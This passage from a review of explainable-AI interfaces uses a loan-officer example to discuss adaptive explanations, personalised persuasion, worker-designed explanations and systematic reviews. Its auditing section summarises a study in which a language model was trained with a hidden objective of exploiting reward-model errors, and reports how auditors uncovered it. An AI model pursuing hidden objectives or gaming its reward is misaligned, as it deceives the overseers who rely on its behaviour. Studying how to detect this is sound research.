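The model's raw confidence scores did not match how often it was right, so the researchers first corrected them using separate data. They then set the threshold at the median (89.2% for beer and 88.9% for books), so that half of the reviews fell on each side. Both sets of reviews happened to divide in the same way:

| Confidence | AI right | AI wrong | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
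| Above the threshold | 24 | 1 | For the AI's answer |
| Below the threshold | 18 | 7 | For both answers |

Participants who used the adaptive version agreed with low-confidence recommendations less often than those who always saw highlights for the AI's answer alone. But they were not significantly more accurate than participants who saw just the recommendation and the confidence score (p = 0.31 for beer, 0.28 for books and 0.87 for the test questions). On the beer reviews, the group without explanations was right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone.

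One possible reason is that most of the recommendations were correct even below the threshold. If participants became more sceptical and rejected an extra tenth of those 25 recommendations, without being able to tell the good ones from the bad, they would on average lose 1.8 correct answers and avoid 0.7 errors. The rule also does nothing about the single confident mistake, which is shown with only the highlights that support it.

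When one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, accuracy was not significantly higher than with highlights from LIME. But on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked phrases found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The gap was similar on the other two tasks. A bank that adjusted its threshold based on officers' ratings would probably have concluded that the rule worked.

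### How much an explanation could improve decisions

A selection rule can only choose among the available explanations, so its benefit depends on how much those explanations could add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to measure this. They first specify what is uncertain in the decision, what the person can do, and how many points each action earns in each situation. They then compare real people's scores with the score of a hypothetical ideal reader who knows exactly how every detail of a case relates to the outcome.

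Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 past loan applicants repaid, and that each correct decision earns one point. Without looking at the files, the ideal reader would approve everyone and score 70. After reading the files, the ideal reader scores 85. Officers who see the model's recommendation but no explanation score 78, and the ideal reader could do no better than 78 by looking only at the officers' decisions. With an explanation, the officers score 80. The framework gives three values:

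| Value of the explanation | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Ideal reader's score with the case information, minus the score without it | 85 − 70 = 15 |
| Human-complementary | Ideal reader's score with the case information, minus the ideal reader's score with only people's own decisions | 85 − 78 = 7 |
| Behavioural | People's actual score with the explanation, minus their actual score without it | 80 − 78 = 2 |

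The officers could gain up to 7 more points, and the explanation helps them gain 2. If a bank found a theoretical value close to zero, it would know before running any experiment that explaining individual cases could help very little.

Guo and colleagues prove that, whatever the method, an explanation computed from the model's inputs and output gives an ideal reader nothing new, because this reader could already work out everything relevant from those inputs and output. An explanation can therefore help only people who would miss some of the information in the file on their own. To compare methods, they calculate how much the ideal reader could improve on people's own decisions by seeing the explanation but not the file.

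They applied this to the two sets of reviews from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, leaving out the law school questions. Almost none of the explanations contained useful information that was missing from people's own decisions, so both of the displays available to the rule had little to offer. The behavioural value of the adaptive version was one percentage point on the book reviews (95% confidence interval 0 to 2) and minus one on the beer reviews (−2 to 0).

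Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, a task they do badly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the gain may therefore not have come from learning which words influenced the model.

They recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what they are missing, and then choosing explanations that supply it. This advice is practical, but they claimed that the framework would have predicted the result on the beer and book reviews only after that result was known. The calculation needs past cases with known outcomes, and for texts and images it also depends on how the researchers group similar cases. In the loan example, the file does not show that the four enquiries belong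 to one search for a loan, but the officer knows this. Guo and colleagues suggest using people's decisions as a stand-in for such private knowledge, which works only if the knowledge affected those decisions.

### Recommendations from similar systems

A bank could also copy the explanations that others have used. *iSee* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that recommends combinations of explanation methods to the designers of AI systems. The platform uses case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. Each stored case describes an AI system and its users, and includes the combination of explanations the system used and the users' feedback.

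For a new lending model, the platform would work like this:

1. The designer describes the model, its users and the questions they ask.
2. The platform keeps only stored cases with the same kind of data, such as tables or images.
3. It scores the similarity of each remaining case, attribute by attribute, and averages the scores. For users' questions, the score is the share of the new users' questions that the old case covers.
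4. It recommends the combination from the most similar case. If some questions remain unanswered, it borrows the missing parts from other similar cases.
5. The designer edits the result, tries it on users through a chatbot, and can store it as a new case.

Suppose an old case matches the new one perfectly on the AI's task (1) and closely on the type of model (0.8), and covers half of the questions (0.5). If those were the only attributes, its similarity would be (1 + 0.8 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.77.

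The recommendation is a branching plan. In one sample plan, a user who asks why the model gave its output gets a GradCAM heat map, followed by similar cases if they want to verify the answer. A further question about what the model did leads to Integrated Gradients. Everyone in the same user group gets the same plan, so the platform adapts to the group when the system is designed, and afterwards only to each person's questions.

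Wijekoon and colleagues tested the platform with six designers, who took about 26 minutes on average to describe their systems and obtain a plan. The designers found the platform motivating and novel, but all of them needed prompting, and it scored below average on dependability, partly because of worries about security. The study did not involve reviewers, so it does not show whether the recommended plans improve decisions.

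The method depends on the quality of the stored cases, most of which came from a review of the published literature, with a few from industry. The feedback comes from a questionnaire on learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. It doesn't affect the similarity score, so a combination that users disliked could rank as high as one they liked unless somebody removed it. The platform could spread good practice, but it could equally spread popular combinations that don't improve accuracy. One way to test this would be to give some reviewers the recommended combination and others a random one from the same library.

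### Learning a rule from past decisions

Reinforcement learning learns a selection rule from which choices led to good results. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used it to decide how much help people should get with each decision. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to become more flexible. A simulated AI recommended one set and gave a reason.

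The algorithm distinguishes situations, called *states*, by five features:

- the participant's need for cognition (low or high)
- the consideration that decides the question (exercise intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety)
- whether the AI is right
- the participant's accuracy so far on questions of that type (low or high)
- the participant's score on three questions at the start, without help (low or high)

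This makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each one, the algorithm can choose between four *actions*: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that opens both. The *reward* tells it how well an action turned out:

reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here p is 1 if the participant answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and d is scored the same way for a later question of that type, answered without help. The algorithm optimizes for immediate accuracy when λ is 0 and for learning when λ is 1.

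The researchers collected data by having 142 people answer questions with randomly varied help. The algorithm estimated the value of each action in each state. In the accuracy version, which ignores later questions, that value is roughly the share of correct answers. If participants in a given state were right 8 times out of 10 with a recommendation and 6 times out of 10 with an explanation alone, the rule picks the recommendation. The learning version also counts the rewards expected from later questions. The data were thin, since 142 people with 24 assisted questions each provide an average of only about 13 decisions per combination of state and action.

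Two further experiments tested the resulting rules on new participants:

| | Experiment 1 (316 people) | Experiment 2 (964 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Always showing a recommendation and explanation | The same, always showing an explanation alone, and random help |
| Accuracy rule | More accurate decisions for people with low and high need for cognition | More accurate than all three alternatives for both groups |
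| People and AI together against the AI alone | 75% against 71% for high need for cognition | 77% against 73% for low need for cognition |
| Learning rule | No better than always showing everything; better than the accuracy rule for low need for cognition | No reliable difference from any other rule |

These are the best results for any adaptive interface discussed so far, and the comparison with random help rules out variety as the cause. But one of the five features is whether the AI is right, and a working system would not have that information. If it did, it could correct the wrong recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that including this feature is an unrealistic simplification.

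The accuracy rule mostly showed the recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and often withheld help when it was wrong, which probably accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. A real system would have to use the AI's confidence instead. On the beer and book reviews, hiding every recommendation below the confidence threshold would have removed 18 correct recommendations along with 7 wrong ones.

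It is also unclear how much personal traits contribute. The accuracy rules for people with low and high need for cognition did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). Measuring the benefit of personalisation would require another group that got the rule designed for the opposite type of person.

In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they always saw an explanation alone than when they also saw a recommendation, but they also over-relied on the AI more. The better interface for a bank would therefore depend on whether it cared more about its officers' current decisions or about how much they learned.

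### Rewriting an explanation for a profile

A language model can reword an explanation without changing its content. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system that does this for explanations of task plans. In one example, planning software assigns jobs on a building site to three robots and one worker. COMPASS has a language model explain the plan to experts in planning and robotics, to finance and administrative staff, or to people with no special knowledge.

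The system also adjusts to the individual's attention and understanding, which it cannot observe directly. It keeps a probability for each possible level and updates these probabilities from the user's reactions. As an invented example, suppose a user is equally likely to be attentive or inattentive, and that inattentive users reject a long explanation 80% of the time and attentive users 40%. After a rejection, the probability that this user is inattentive rises from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. The system then chooses the tone, level of detail and format predicted to work best, and adds them to the language model's instructions.

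Vázquez and colleagues generated 72 explanations with three language models and ran a study with 32 participants. They describe the results as initial insights into how people perceive the explanations and how well the adaptation works, and as the basis for a longer, more detailed study. Users who like an explanation written for their profile will not necessarily make better decisions with it.

The system selects explanations partly by how likely the user is to accept them. This is risky for reviewers, because an explanation of a wrong recommendation should make them doubt the recommendation. The language model may also drop something important when it rewrites an explanation. For example, a shorter version of a SHAP explanation might leave out the warning that a score does not show what would happen if the input changed, and non-experts are likely to need that warning most.

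### Wrong inferences about the reviewer

Any rule for adapting an interface to its user can be wrong about that user. In the exercise study, participants with a low need for cognition opened the AI's advice 21% of the time when it was behind a button, compared with 52% for the others. If designers took unopened explanations as a sign that an officer did not need them, the interface would give the least help to the people least inclined to look for it. The study also divided participants at the median score on four questions. An interface that used the same split could treat two officers with almost the same score differently.

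Conversations give software more information about a user, but also more ways to misjudge them. Liu, Li and Briskin (2026), in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, propose software that builds a model of its audience from the questions people ask, how far they follow them up, and how consistently they act. They warn that the memory features of current chatbots may not distinguish what users know from what they misunderstand. An officer who often talks about "contributions" may understand SHAP well or may be misreading the charts. The software could ask test questions to find out, but Liu and colleagues point out that this risks disrupting the explanation.

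*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the fact most likely to be new to the user, based on a record of earlier interactions. In its example, a household robot puts a birthday cake outside instead of in the fridge. The user already knows that the cake must stay cool, so the useful explanation might be that the cake is too big for the fridge or that the patio is cold.

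This could make explanations much shorter, but it fits reviewing less well. Spillner and colleagues assume that people ask for an explanation because something surprised them. A loan officer who agrees with a wrong recommendation is not surprised and may never ask. If the officer discussed credit enquiries with the system last week, the system might also leave them out as familiar, even though they are what the officer needs to check in this case.

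### Different explanations for the same case

If an interface chooses explanations based on personal traits, two officers who review the same applicant could see different explanations and reach different decisions. A confidence threshold avoids this problem because everyone sees the same display for the same case. The rule in the exercise study also depends on a person's recent accuracy, so the same officer might see different help for the same applicant on Monday than on Friday.

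Average accuracy, the main outcome in these experiments, can hide disagreement between officers. Suppose two officers each decide correctly on 80 of 100 applicants. They agree about everyone if they make the same 20 mistakes, but disagree about 40 applicants if their mistakes fall on different people. Those 40 applicants' loans then depend on which officer reviews the file. That adaptive explanations increase such disagreement is still only an inference from how the rules work. A bank could test it by giving pairs of officers the same files, showing some pairs identical explanations and others individually chosen ones, and comparing how often each group disagrees.

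### Persuasion

An explanation that suits a person can also be more persuasive, whether or not the recommendation is right. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested this with 240 people and a choice that had no single correct answer. Participants ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. Each stock came with one argument for investing and one against. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's own.

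The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation independently, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. With *style-based* personalisation, the AI matched its communication style to the participant's personality. With *context-based* personalisation, it framed its arguments around the participant's demographics and values. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

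Style had no reliable effect on the rankings, but context raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Participants' ratings of the AI did not detectably change on any of seven measures, including correctness, intelligence and two kinds of trust (p ≥ 0.47 after correction for multiple tests). Small differences in the ratings remain possible, but a bank that monitored only trust and satisfaction would probably have missed the change in behaviour.

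Participants did report feeling more influenced. Those who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. An exploratory analysis suggests that people with less investment experience were more susceptible.

Because several rankings were defensible, the experiment does not show that personalisation made anyone's choice worse. It also tested advice on a personal preference, whereas a loan officer judges a model's output. Still, an adaptive interface would use a similar method to select the reasons most relevant to a particular officer. If personalised reasons swayed officers towards wrong recommendations in the same way, they would increase overreliance, much as the GPT-4 agent in the loan experiment apparently did. Testing this would require a version of the experiment in which the task has correct answers and a known share of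 the advice is bad.

### User control

One response to these risks is to let users control the adaptation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the people who work with a system should set its objectives, rather than have managers impose them, and decide which personal information it may use. Otherwise an employer could use a measure of skill or motivation to discriminate between workers. Rahman and colleagues recommend making the AI's goals and its use of personal information visible, letting users control personalisation, and checking how decisions change as well as how users rate the AI.

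Giving users control would help with some of the problems. An officer who could see the entry "knows about credit enquiries" could correct it, and one who could switch to the standard display could check whether a colleague would have seen the same reasons. Control is a weaker defence against persuasion. Participants in the stock experiment recognised the personalisation and felt its influence, but still moved towards the AI's ranking.

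Settings also work only for people who use them, and people don't always choose what helps them. Vázquez and colleagues designed COMPASS to work without feedback because stating preferences takes effort and the answers are often inconsistent. The results on the beer and book reviews suggest that letting officers pick explanations by preference would raise their satisfaction more than their accuracy.

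A bank could show every officer the same recommendation, the same main reasons for and against it, and the same warnings about what the explanation leaves out. Officers could then choose the length, the format and any additional methods. This would give up some of the possible benefit of adaptation, but the clearest gain in accuracy so far came from a rule that used information about when the AI was wrong.

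## Interviews, prototypes and audits: how reviewers use several methods

A bank that let its officers choose additional explanation methods would need to know which ones they would ask for. Researchers have studied this by interviewing people, having them design explanations, and watching them try prototypes. Participants in most of these studies did not have to accept or reject an AI system's output, so their choices and comments show what people want and what confuses them, but not whether several methods would improve their decisions.

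### What people choose for different purposes

*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports 2019 interviews with 32 people who had no technical knowledge of AI. The interviews used four imagined situations: estimating a house's price, checking one's diabetes risk, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. For each purpose, such as detecting bias, participants first described the information they would need. They then looked at cards, each showing one kind of explanation, and picked and ranked the ones that would serve that purpose. A few cards instead gave background information, such as the model's accuracy or its training data.

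The text of the paper refers to ten purposes, but the results cover eleven, because they treat outputs that the user expected separately from outputs that the user did not. These six are the most relevant to reviewers:

| Purpose | Rounds of choosing | Most frequent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how far to trust the AI | 38 | Details of the output, such as its range or certainty (53%), and performance figures (53%) |
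| Check an unexpected output | 46 | Feature attribution (61%), similar cases (54%) |
| Check an expected output | 21 | Feature attribution (62%), similar cases (57%) |
| Detect bias | 20 | Feature attribution (60%), performance figures (60%) |
| Get a better outcome | 22 | Counterfactuals (82%), a curve of one feature's effect (59%) |
| Write a report | 14 | Rules (86%) |

Feature attribution had the widest appeal. Participants picked it at least half of the time for eight of the eleven purposes, whereas counterfactuals and rules were popular for only a few. Across all 248 rounds, they picked about 4.5 cards per round on average, roughly 3.2 with explanations and 1.3 with background information. They therefore wanted about three explanations for a single purpose, which supports offering several.

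But picking a card takes almost no effort, and the results suggest that people pick more cards than they would read. Participants said they would have less reason to look at an explanation when the AI's output matched their expectations, and one said they would not "waste my time" on it. Yet they picked an average of 4.8 cards for expected outputs and 4.7 for unexpected ones. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on predicting student dropout, people spent much less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. A loan officer could likewise ask for three explanations of every refusal but not open any of them when the refusal looks right.

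Participants also did not always understand the explanations they asked for. Only seven clearly understood what a typical case was, and others confused it with a similar case. Seven found decision trees hard to interpret. Participants tended to assume that the features in an attribution chart acted independently and caused the outcome. When they saw similar cases, they compared them and made up an account of the model's reasoning, although the cards did not show how the model had reached its output.

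To reduce the detail, several participants suggested ranking the features and showing the numbers only on request, or starting with short rules and adding conditions for those who wanted them. One wanted to see only the rules that applied to their own house. Like the layers Springer and Whittaker proposed, these are reasonable ideas from interviews that still need testing.

### Explanations that workers designed

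Lay people imagining a house sale may want different things from someone who uses an AI system at work every day. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *The AI-DEC*, therefore worked with 16 people who had used such systems in their jobs for at least three months: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each first went through the XAI Question Bank and chose the five kinds of question that mattered most to them. They then designed explanations with a deck of cards covering four choices:

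- *Content*: what the explanation contains, such as causes, counterfactuals, examples or performance figures.
- *Modality*: its format, such as a list, a diagram or plain language.
- *Frequency*: when it appears, such as at a set moment, gradually or on request.
- *Direction*: whether the system only delivers information (one-way), the user can reply and ask questions (two-way), or several people can take part (multi-way).

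Participants could combine as many cards as they liked and add their own. A loan officer designed one explanation for working out what to do after the system's decision, and a radiologist designed two for the reasons behind an output, one for experts and one for trainees:

| | Loan officer | Radiologist, for experts | Radiologist, for trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Causes and counterfactuals | Alternative possibilities, metrics and rankings | Causes, metrics and examples |
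| Modality | List | List | Lists, diagrams and plain language |
| Frequency | On request | On request | After each output |
| Direction | Two-way | One-way | Two-way |

The loan officer wanted a what-if tool to change an application and see what happened, asking, "What if I made this change? Can I increase my loan amount?" The purpose was to help a borrower get a loan. The finance workers' automated underwriting systems decided whether to approve or refuse an application, and the workers explained the decision to customers and advised them. An officer could use the same tool to discover that a refusal depends on four credit enquiries, but only by using it to question the refusal.

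Healthcare workers made the final decision themselves, and some of them did want to find errors. An emergency physician asked for graphs, metrics and a breakdown of the reasoning to judge whether the output was correct, and also asked for a way to send corrections back to the system. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers' needs depend on the AI system's role and on the workers' own values. That fits these examples, but the three groups also differed in training, the kind of system and how serious a mistake would be, and each had only five or six people.

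In other designs, the explanations varied over time. A recruiting director wanted detailed explanations while staff were learning a system and shorter ones once they used it routinely. A crew member at a large chain wanted the scheduling system to explain itself when it was uncertain, so that staff could step in. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar confidence threshold on reviews, but it did not make people significantly more accurate.

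A newly hired banker wanted to see what senior colleagues had decided in similar cases, because repeatedly asking the manager was uncomfortable. Such examples could teach new bankers the bank's standards, but they could also pass on the senior colleagues' mistakes. If senior colleagues had routinely accepted the system's errors, accepting those errors would look like good practice to a new banker.

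The sessions produced designs on cards rather than working interfaces, so they do not show how often an expert would open the radiologist's on-request explanation when the output was wrong.

### A prototype with four methods

*IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) describes an interface that leaves much of this choice to the user. It offers LIME, SHAP, anchors, and DiCE, a method that generates different counterfactuals for one case. Users can switch between these methods and between formats such as text, tables and charts. A guide explains which method suits which question, and a separate tab shows the training data. The interface also has a recommended view for each of five groups: developers, users, businesses, regulators and people affected by the model's decisions.

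Three experts and four lay users tried most of the features, and the researchers then interviewed each of them for one to two hours. Their responses were positive overall. One lay user had no prior knowledge of the subject but could answer most of the exercise questions alone, and another found the guide and the names of the explanations helpful. One expert thought lay users would need more context, and the other two wanted more ways for developers to explore the data.

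Speckmann and colleagues conclude that people find the interface helpful for transparency and that tailoring explanations to different users is crucial. The interviews hardly tested the second conclusion. The experts all had doctorates in information systems, and the lay users were aged 25 to 30 with at most a year's experience of machine learning. The researchers do not describe any of them as a regulator, a business owner or a person affected by a model's decision. A test of tailoring would also need some people to use a view designed for a different group.

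The example was unusually easy as well. The model classified iris flowers from four measurements, so every chart had at most four features. A lending model with 50 inputs would produce much longer charts and many more possible counterfactuals. The example also didn't require anyone to decide whether to accept a classification that would affect someone else.

Even with four features, the interface gives users two answers to why the model produced its output, because LIME and SHAP both produce attributions. The guide can explain how the methods differ, but a user who gets two different rankings still has to choose between them, and even data scientists often fall back on a favourite method. The positive interviews do not show whether four methods are too many, because in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, higher usefulness ratings went with lower self-reliance.

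### Filters, labels and editable images

An interface can also let people adjust a single explanation. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied three ways of doing this with 24 people who had varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching. Each person looked at explanations of how a model identified birds from photographs. These were heat maps, scores for concepts such as "wings", or image regions that the model had supposedly learned to look for. Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones:

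- *Filtering*: a slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- *Overlays*: pointing at part of the explanation showed the name of that part of the bird or where it was in the photograph.
- *Counterfactuals*: six menus changed features of the bird, such as the colour of its wings, and the prediction and explanation changed with them.

Participants had about two minutes to explore each of the 12 versions, then answered questions about which parts of the bird were most and least important to the model. Half of the 24 participants said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, and 18 liked the overlays. On average, people preferred overlays to the static version (p < 0.01) and to counterfactuals (p = 0.02).

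Half of the participants found the counterfactuals overwhelming. The six menus had two options each, which allowed 64 possible images, and nine people struggled with this number. Eleven had trouble telling which edit had caused which change. In 61 of the 72 trials with counterfactuals, participants dealt with this by making one edit at a time and undoing it before trying the next.

Although counterfactuals overwhelmed some participants, twenty found them helpful for understanding the model's reasoning at a high level. Sixteen participants had been confused by the static concept-based explanations, and six of them cleared up their confusion by editing the image and watching the scores change. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions.

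Panigrahi and colleagues recommend starting with a static view that contains enough information for a first interpretation and making the interactive features optional. A bank could do this by putting a what-if tool beside a short standard explanation. The researchers based this advice on participants' comments and did not test different default views.

They also suggest limiting the possible edits, perhaps to one at a time. That would reduce the 64 images to the original and six variations, and make the effect of each edit obvious. In lending, however, this limit could mislead an officer. The earlier applicant failed both an income test and a debt test, so fixing only one would still lead to rejection, and the officer would conclude that neither income nor debt mattered. A better design might start from a counterfactual that the software has found, with both changes already made, and let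 the officer undo them one by one.

The study has other limits for reviewers. The explanations were mock-ups, and participants did not judge whether the model had identified the bird correctly. The interactive heat map also lacked the static one's colour gradient, so the versions differed in more than interactivity. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing an image until the explanation agrees with what they already believe. An officer who favours an applicant could do the same with a what-if tool, trying small changes until one produces an approval.

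### How often researchers study several methods

For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. Of these, 55 (67%) used a single explanation method, 23 (28%) used several in one system, and 4 compared methods with each other.

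A system that uses several methods may still give only one kind of explanation, for example if it combines two forms of attribution. In 58 of the 82 studies, people saw feature importance, and in 36 of those they saw no other kind of explanation. Only 8 studies included counterfactuals. Healthcare researchers have therefore mostly tested one familiar kind of explanation. The use of several methods in 23 systems does not by itself show that combining them helped.

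The reviews appear to differ on how many explanation interfaces are interactive. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues count a display as interactive if users can change what they see, including by filtering or opening a tooltip, and 17 of their 82 studies had such a display. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) covers 146 publications and lists 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones, so the interactive share is 95 of 142. An older survey, *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024), covers publications up to May 2022 and lists 24 of 53 as interactive, or 24 of 46 without the seven that had not designed an interface.

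| Review | What it covers | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Healthcare studies with a working AI system | 17 of 82 (21%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Studies in one computer science library, up to May 2022 | 24 of 46 with a designed interface (52%) |
| Cappuccio and colleagues | Studies of explanation interfaces in any field | 95 of 142 classified (67%) |

Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers searched. Cappuccio and colleagues required publications to contain "interface" or a word beginning with "interact", which favours interactive designs. The healthcare review had no such requirement and includes many studies that pair medical images with a fixed heat map. All three percentages come from reviews of published research, so none is an estimate for the AI systems that companies and hospitals use.

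The three reviews give no comparable figure for adaptive interfaces. Cappuccio and colleagues call interactivity and adaptability the two key aspects of an explanation interface, but the 13 characteristics they recorded for each publication include interactivity and not adaptability. The other two reviews also classify interfaces as interactive or not, but have no category for adaptive ones. An interactive interface need not be adaptive, so the counts in the table don't show how many interfaces adapt.

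The reviews also show that researchers seldom measure the outcomes that matter most to a reviewer's employer. The healthcare review lists 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured how well people did the task with the system, and only 2 that measured reliance. In the review by Cappuccio and colleagues, 33 interface evaluations covered trust and 14 covered task performance.

The radiologist in the card sessions assumed that experts and beginners need different explanations, but few studies test this. Of the 82 healthcare studies in the review, 25 included people with different levels of experience, but only nine analysed whether experience affected anything else. Researchers also seldom ask users what they need before building an interface. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, 85% of publications involved people in evaluating a system, but only 28% involved them in analysing needs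 beforehand, and 17% did both.

### Auditing a model

Model auditors investigate how a model behaves in general, and they may spend hours or days on it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a problem that the researchers had planted. The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The trained model tended to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things it had not been rewarded for in training.

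Four teams that did not know about this objective looked for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into components that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

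Unlike the interviews, this exercise had a right answer, so it measured whether people with several tools succeeded. It did not measure how much the variety of tools contributed, because three teams had both the model's internals and the training data, and the fourth had neither. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result. The teams also knew they were looking for a problem, whereas a loan officer usually has no warning that a particular recommendation might be wrong.

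The time a reviewer has affects what an interface should offer. If a set of extra tools takes ten minutes per application, an officer who reviews 30 applications a day would spend five hours on them and have little time for anything else. An auditor could spend the same five hours once, learning a tool to use for the rest of the investigation. The officer therefore needs a short default view and one quick check, while the auditor has time to try tools that often reveal nothing useful.

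Auditors also use different tools for different stages of the same inquiry. For example, a global attribution chart might lead an auditor to suspect that a lending model penalises certain postcodes. The auditor could then change the postcode for 1,000 applicants, rerun the model to see how many recommendations change, and search the training data for a cause. An interface for this work should make it easy to carry a group of cases from one tool to the next, save the results and repeat a test later, which matters much more than showing all the charts on one screen.

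The what-if menus that overwhelmed people in the bird study would suit an auditor better. Looking at all 64 images for 20 seconds each would take about 21 minutes, far more than the two minutes participants had but a small part of a day's work. Software could also run all the combinations and list those that changed the prediction.

An auditor with time to try hundreds of changes will probably find some that look suspicious by chance. The interface should record every test, including those with no suspicious result, and let the auditor retest suspicious results on new cases. For the officer, it only needs to record the first decision, the explanations opened and the final decision.
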